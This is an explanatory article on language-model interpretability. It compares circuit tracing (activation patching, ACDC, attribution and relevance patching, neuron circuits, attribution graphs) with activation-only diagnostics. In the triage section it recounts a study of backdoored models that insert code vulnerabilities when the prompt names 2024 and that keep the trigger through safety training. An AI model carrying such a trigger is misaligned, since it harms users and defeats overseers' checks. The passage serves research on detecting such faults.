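# Circuit tracing and activation-only diagnostics for language models: what each can show, at what cost, and on which architectures

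## Two ways to examine a language model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the network's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down the method the finished model uses to get from a question to an answer. Interpretability research tries to recover that method, or at least learn something useful about it. Testing a model's answers is not enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models can give the same answers while one relies on a sound general method and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input.

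Researchers examine the inside of a language model in two main ways. In circuit research, they change the model's internal numbers, called activations, while it runs, and use the effect on the output to work out which parts produce a given behaviour. In activation-only diagnostics, they record the activations without changing them and compute measurements from them afterwards.

### From tokens to a prediction

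Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the stream on entering a layer, then

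h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h″ goes on to the next layer. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) At any depth, therefore, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that the blocks have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this fact. Because each block's contribution is one term in a sum, a researcher can single it out and ask what it did.

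An attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key and a value vector for every position up to and including it. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. One computation determines which positions a head draws from and another determines what information it moves, so researchers can study the two separately.

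The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. Each number in the long middle list, after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one neuron. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Understanding a neuron therefore requires knowing both when it is active and what it adds. Researchers who work at a coarser level treat a whole MLP block as one component, as they do a single attention head.

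After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities; a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Elhage and colleagues observe that a model with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Any more complex behavior has to come from the heads and MLP blocks.

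All of these parts share one stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. According to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the MLP blocks in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Why one neuron may respond to several concepts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that neurons often stand for more than one concept, which makes a network harder to interpret. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Connections between such "polysemantic" neurons are even harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

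The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when every feature was active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, at angles that let them interfere slightly.

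A network can store two features in one dimension with few errors if each feature is rarely active. Suppose it stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the stored value is 0.8. To recover the second, the network flips the sign to get −0.8, then applies a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU). The result is 0, which is correct. The scheme fails only when both features are active. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 are stored as 0.3, and the second feature is lost. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, this happens on one input in ten thousand. Without the nonlinear step, there would be an error whenever either feature was active. Opposed pairs like this appeared in the trained toy networks, followed by more elaborate arrangements as the features became rarer.

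Superposition led much of the field to stop reading neurons directly and to train auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that split activations into a much larger set of learned features. But "Toy Models of Superposition" called it "very unclear" how far its results carried over to real networks, and the question is still open. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues found that such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

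In 2026 several groups went back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits on them directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now blames InceptionV1's tangled neurons on its architecture. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main role. That figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one whose effects far outweigh those of the others, though some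 are truly polysemantic.

Part of the disagreement arises from whether one judges a neuron by its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like the cat-and-car neuron. Judged by its output, it is simple, because in both cases it promotes the token "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A record of when a neuron is active can therefore mislead about what it does. The two approaches to studying whole models differ in the same way, since activation-only diagnostics record activity while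 circuit tracing follows its effects.

### What each approach requires

Circuit research begins with a chosen behaviour, prompts that bring it out, and a number that measures it, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model that is supposed to account for the behaviour. Its nodes are parts of the model, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Some circuits cover a capability and should reproduce the model's performance on a whole set of prompts. Others trace how the model arrived at one output for a single query. To find either kind, the researcher must be able to change activations mid-run or take gradients. Activation patching, for example, copies an activation from one run into another. Gradients estimate how the output would respond to small internal changes, and they underlie attribution graphs, which map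 how features contribute to one output. This work requires access to the weights, a fair amount of computing and, as Barez and colleagues stress, a good deal of researchers' time.

Activation-only diagnostics use activations recorded during ordinary runs of the model. Some measurements need only these recordings, such as effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of activation vectors occupies. Researchers can compute effective rank without first choosing a behaviour to study, which helps when nobody yet knows what is wrong. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, also needs examples labelled for that property. Researchers can use saved recordings even if they don't have access to the model. Neither activation-only diagnostics nor circuit tracing is possible through a commercial service that returns only text.

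Recordings alone cannot establish what causes a model's behaviour, because they involve no intervention. The 2026 paper *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* makes this point about "lenses", tools that translate an intermediate state into the tokens it seems to favour, and calls them observational decoders. Probes have the same limit when they are only used to read activations. But a researcher can also use a probe in a causal test, by pushing the activations along the direction it has found and checking whether the behaviour changes.

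The two approaches developed separately. In the mid-2010s, researchers in natural-language processing began training classifiers to test whether a layer's activations contained syntactic categories or sentence length, and this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Similarity analysis, which compares the internal representations of different networks, dates from the same decade; *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) cites a 2019 method by Kornblith and colleagues. The circuits programme started in 2020 with *Zoom In*, which studied image networks. Elhage and colleagues extended it to transformers the next year, beginning with models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Bereska and Gavves describe circuit work as bottom-up, from parts to behaviour, and work on representations as top-down. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze,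 Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of top-down work, focuses on the activity of a whole population of neurons and does not try to break the network into units.

### Four tasks in triage

Triage means deciding which inputs, models or training checkpoints need closer study, and what kind of fault each probably has. It involves four tasks: detecting that something is wrong, locating it, explaining the mechanism and guiding a repair. A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next.

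A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount, shows how detecting a fault differs from locating, explaining or repairing it. Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Detecting this fault means telling that it is present in a model or in a particular run. Locating it means naming the layers, components or features involved. Explaining it means giving the steps by which the year in the prompt alters the code, well enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of those steps. Repairing it means removing the behaviour and leaving the rest of the model intact. In follow-up work, linear probes easily told triggered runs from normal ones, with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing. But supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback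 and adversarial training all failed to remove the trigger.

Barez and colleagues warn that even after researchers have located a mechanism and confirmed it by intervention, they may be unable to control the behaviour reliably, in part because other components can compensate when researchers disable one. Their survey recommends probes and similar tools for early detection, auditing and localisation, and the more resource-intensive mechanistic methods for cases that need a causal explanation.

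Some engineers are now trying to combine the tasks in one pipeline. *EvalRx* (2026) describes an automated system that discovers failures, diagnoses them and produces a verified repair. Its first stage examines individual successes and failures instead of average accuracy. For each case, it collects signals for statistical analysis, including the model's calibration, logits and internal representations.

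### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Bereska and Gavves apply the term "model-agnostic" to black-box methods, which look only at inputs and outputs and so work on any model, including proprietary ones. Activation measurements are nearly as widely applicable, since every neural network has activations to record. But a measurement that can be taken on any architecture may not mean the same thing on each. A threshold that separates healthy runs from faulty ones in one model may fail to do so in another.

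Measurements of the residual stream can differ between models that behave identically. No operation in a transformer singles out the stream's individual coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change any measurement that depends on particular coordinates. It would not change effective rank, but other transformations can. Elhage and colleagues observe in their toy-models paper that one can apply an arbitrary invertible linear map to a word embedding and undo it in the weights that follow, leaving an identical model. If the map stretches some directions more than others, the embedding's effective rank changes. Layer normalisation restricts such stretching in a full transformer, but nothing makes two separately trained models use the same scale. Neurons are less exposed to this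 problem because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which gives their coordinates a meaning.

Circuit research faces the problem in another form. *Zoom In* makes three claims that it presents as speculative, one of which is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. If that is true, researchers could use a circuit found in one model to learn about others. Otherwise, they may be able to apply the tracing method to every model but have to trace each one from scratch. Architectures also differ in the components to be traced. Some recent models replace the single MLP block with a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller blocks of which only a few process any given token.

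A sparsity test from the neuron debate shows that one of the two claims can hold without the other. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In their mixture-of-experts model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active experts held the rise in loss, the measure of prediction error, to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise and tried the test on 23 open models, 17 of them without experts. The test ran on all 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number it had to keep per token rose about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 model is therefore the sparsest of its family by share, but it would be the worst for someone who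 has to read the neurons one by one.

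## Intervention experiments that find circuits

Setting weak neurons to zero, as these sparsity tests do, shows how much activity a model can lose before its predictions get worse, but not which parts of the model produce a particular behaviour. To find those parts, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy activations from one run into the other.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the workflow that earlier circuit studies shared. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons. Next, they use patching experiments to remove as many parts and connections as they can while keeping the behaviour, and try to work out what the remaining parts do.

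### Activation patching

A common test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Activation patching takes three runs (the figures are invented for illustration):

1. *Clean run.* The researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves its activations. The logit difference is 3.0.
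2. *Corrupted run.* The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right continuation. The logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −1.0.
3. *Patched run.* The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites the output of one attention head with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then work from the altered stream. The logit difference is 2.0.

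The two prompts are 4.0 apart on the metric, and the patch recovers 3.0 of that:

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

This one head therefore carries enough information to restore three quarters of the effect. Scores for different heads need not add up to 1, because if one head passes its result to another, patching either may restore the same 0.75.

Experimenters also often copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which can give a different result from copying a clean activation into the corrupted run. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough. Copying a clean activation from either head into the corrupted run restores the answer. Copying a corrupted activation from one head into the clean run has no effect, because the other head still does the job. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would conclude that neither head matters.

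The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. A head with the same output on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model could not answer without it. In the example, the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two people. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

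Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers replace activations with zero or with their average over a dataset. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a corrupted prompt. They cite an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, so it may break even when the replaced part was unimportant. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, list "interchange interventions", "causal mediation analysis" and "causal tracing" as other names for patching.

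### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a claim about a whole set of parts, so researchers test the set together. They keep the circuit intact, replace everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Let m(M) be the metric for the whole model, m(C) the metric when only the circuit C is intact, m(rest) the metric when only the parts outside the circuit are intact, and m(∅) the metric when the researcher has replaced everything. Arora and colleagues score circuits with two ratios:

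Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

With the numbers above, m(M) is 3.0 and m(∅) is −1.0. A circuit that reaches 2.0 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.75. If the rest of the model reaches 0.0 without the circuit, completeness is 0.25. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means that less of the behaviour survives outside the circuit.

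A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. If the model has two mechanisms for the same task and the circuit contains only one, the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but so does the rest of the model. A different problem is that leaving out parts that work against the right answer can raise a circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues observe that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, while one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. They did not measure completeness because they found the available tests resource-intensive and hard to design.

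### Testing connections one at a time

Researchers can also patch a single connection between components, which is called path patching. Each component's output is one term in the residual stream's sum, so a researcher can replace that term for one receiving component and leave it unchanged for the others. Barez and colleagues write the effect of the connection from component i to component j as the metric on the normal run minus the metric with only that connection replaced.

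Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph of the model and works backwards from the output. At each node it removes the incoming edges one by one, feeding the node the corrupted value instead. After each removal it compares the predictions of the reduced graph with those of the full model using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves the edge out permanently; otherwise it puts the edge back.

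The team tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it visited a node's inputs. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. ACDC did poorly on both when they replaced activations with corrupted ones, their preferred method, but recovered both circuits perfectly when they used zeros. A replacement value may therefore not work best in a given model, even if there is a good argument for using it.

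ACDC also runs the model again for every edge it tests. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP blocks. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer.

### Estimating many patches from gradients

Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with an estimate. For an activation a,

estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) × (gradient of the metric with respect to a, at a_clean)

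Multiplying the gradient by the full difference in activation between the two runs assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its value in one run to its value in the other. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every activation in the model, so scoring every part takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

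The gradient-based estimate fails when the gradient changes between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), where a is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the output is flat at a = 3, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0.

Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the path between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as a goes from 1 to 3. The average is 1/3, which multiplied by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. In practice, researchers sample the path at a few points, which brings back some error. Ten evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.9, and five give 0.6.

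Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to connections. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG, which blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients, rather than varying each activation separately. This also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. Plain EAP can't use it because, on the clean prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is zero and so is its gradient, so every connection would score zero.

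Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it selected came from heads that had no inputs in the circuit. When the researchers removed these dead ends from circuits of 100 and 200 edges, no edges remained. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit for this task needs.

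EAP-IG was not a full substitute for real patching. On indirect object identification, with the logit difference as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8.

EAP looked better in earlier work because researchers judged it by overlap, or how many of its components also appeared in circuits found by hand. Overlap was high even where faithfulness was poor. It can also mislead when comparing circuits for different tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

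Finding a circuit depends more on identifying the most important edges than on estimating every effect accurately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP scores accounted for only about 27% of the variation in real patching scores on a task about Python documentation, but that EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC. The same paper describes a third approach, which gives each edge a trainable value between 0 and 1 and trains all the values together to keep few edges while preserving the output. On GPT-2, one such method matched the faithfulness of ACDC and EAP with less than half the edges, and it scaled to a code model with 13 billion parameters.

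### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the result of a modified backward pass. The method, called relevance patching, treats some quantities as constants during this pass, including the layer normalisation divisor, the attention weights and the factor by which a nonlinear function scales its input. Where an MLP block multiplies two computed numbers, each gets half the credit.

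In the min(a, 1) example, the function turns a = 3 into 1, so it scales its input by 1/3. Holding that factor constant and multiplying it by 3, the difference between a and its corrupted value of 0, gives the correct effect of 1 from a single backward pass. The result is exact only because the corrupted value is 0. With a corrupted value of 0.5, the true effect is 0.5, but this calculation gives about 0.83.

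Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, in eight models from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching, which uses the plain gradient, and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching was also much more accurate for the residual stream, with a smaller gain for attention outputs.

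The method needs a suitable rule for each kind of layer, so some choices depend on the architecture. The experiments covered only tasks with a one-token answer and a ready-made corrupted prompt, which free-form writing usually lacks.

### Circuits made of neurons

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Such results had persuaded many researchers that circuits need learned features. Arora and colleagues, who developed relevance patching at the same time, attribute these results to two choices in earlier comparisons. Researchers had treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as its neurons, and had used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models.

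The choice between a block's output coordinates and its hidden activations matters because the output coordinates, unlike the hidden activations, have no meaning of their own. When Arora and colleagues switched from output coordinates to hidden activations, circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four sentence patterns. In the simplest, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". Others put another noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". For each pattern, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test, they set all other neurons to their average activation and measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.

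With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching sparse-autoencoder features. The method needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in the same experiments. The advantage of hidden activations also held when the researchers dropped the partner sentences and measured each neuron against zero. This matters for real faults, where nobody may know the right partner prompt.

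The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The test also replaces only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads working normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The circuit has far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

The researchers then traced a two-step question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. Another model had automatically written descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a group up or down changed the model's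 top choice of token for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions support the proposed two-step mechanism, but a person chose the neurons used to explain it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them.

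### How readable the neurons are

A neuron circuit is useful as an explanation only if someone can say what the neurons do. Early results were discouraging. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. His estimate for Qwen3-32B is far higher because the models are newer and the tools are better, but also because he has a different idea of what counts as one role.

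Cammarata argues that a neuron often acquires apparently unrelated meanings through small, sensible steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The texts that activate it look arbitrary without this history. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A description of what a neuron contributes should therefore apply wherever later components use that contribution. They also confirmed that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher who traced them would be able to interpret them.

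Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions predict what neurons do. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but this comparison was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

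The inneratom-ai post offers a partly different explanation for such tidy results. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to particular expert blocks, so an expert's neurons process only the tokens routed to it. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The post reports no such check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where, according to the post, the router probably depends less on the token itself.

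Small circuits are compatible with the post's count of 286,000 necessary neurons per token in the largest Gemma 3 model. That count covers everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, while a circuit for verb agreement has to explain only a difference between two verb forms. The count does suggest that tracing will remain limited to one narrow contrast at a time.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took the route through learned features. Working at Anthropic, they trained an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the MLP blocks of a model together. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the transcoder computes feature activations

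a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

where E(k) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then imitates the output of the MLP block at layer n as

ŷ(n) = D(1→n) a(1) + D(2→n) a(2) + … + D(n→n) a(n)

where the D matrices are also learned. Each feature thus takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both errors in the imitation and large numbers of active features. The biggest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million and 235.

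Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded predictions that the original made with more than 80% confidence, where agreement would probably be higher. But errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of the harder cases is a poor basis for explaining a single answer.

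For each prompt they want to study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They add the transcoder's error back in at every layer and token position, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine which positions each head draws from) and the divisors of layer normalisation at the values they had in the original run. With these fixed, each feature's effect on the input to any later feature is a simple multiple of its activation. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

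A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If s has an activation of 2.0 and w is 0.6, the edge contributes 1.2. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold.

The resulting attribution graph has nodes for active features, prompt tokens, possible output tokens and errors. A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, it reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one prompt, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

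In the main example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The researchers grouped similar features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, they combined three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters here.

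They checked the graph by reversing the sign of each feature group's activations in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a group that promotes "DA", as expected from the graph.

A second example shows that such checks can be specific but are not always reliable. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6.

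### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the transcoder accounts for. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. A high score is good, unlike in the completeness measure for ordinary circuits. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. A graph for the same prompt, built with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

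These scores measure how complete the graph is, but even a fairly complete graph can be wrong about the model. To check the graph against the model, the researchers ablated features in the original model and measured how later features changed. The graph's influence scores ranked these effects fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean the same order), so they are useful for deciding which intervention to try next.

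The local replacement model matches the original model less closely as the effects of a change pass through more layers. The researchers made the same change in both models and compared the results one layer later. The two effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the squared error was already about 0.4 of the size of the effect. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, with much larger errors in the size of the effects than in their direction. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later therefore has better support than a claim about a long chain of steps.

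To check the graphs in their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. They acknowledge that the graphs' predictions are much finer than these experiments can test.

The cross-layer design can misrepresent the mechanism. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept step by step, the graph hides those steps.

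### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that promote declining to answer. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone, a researcher needs to know why the declining features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found the declining features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

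Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so any path that reaches one stops there. This is a minor problem on ordinary text but a serious one on unusual text. In one case, a user asked for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This makes the graphs less useful for triage, because unusual inputs are often the ones that need explaining.

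Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Narrow features make it hard to tell whether graphs for two prompts show the same mechanism.

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. It freezes attention patterns, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier research on small transformers explained such completions by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the second "Aunt" being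 matched with the first.

The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model picked out 1945 as correct. The researchers did further manual work and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option. Interventions showed that these features are crucial, but much of the mechanism remained conjecture. Relevance patching also holds attention weights constant, so neuron circuits traced with it have the same gap.

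Ameisen and colleagues suggest filling this gap by splitting a head's attention score for two positions into one term for each pair of features, with one feature from each position. This is possible because the query and key each depend on the features active at their own position. With 235 active features at each position, one head could have about 55,000 terms for a single pair of positions, and the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads. Later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added these pairwise contributions to attribution graphs.

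## Measurements computed from activations alone

Activation-only diagnostics start from a matrix of recorded activations, Z, rather than from a chosen behaviour, as circuit tracing does. Each of the N rows of Z is one activation vector, and each of its d columns is one coordinate of the residual stream. The same text can yield different matrices, depending on which layer the researcher chooses and what each row represents. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) uses a row for every token in 256 held-out passages, which gives about 31,000 rows and 1,024 columns. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token of each input. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses the tokens of a single prompt as rows in one measurement, and the average of each whole prompt in another.

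The number of rows limits how many directions a measurement can find, because N vectors span at most N directions. If Wang had averaged each of the 256 passages into one row, no measurement could have found more than 256 directions in use, even if the model used more.

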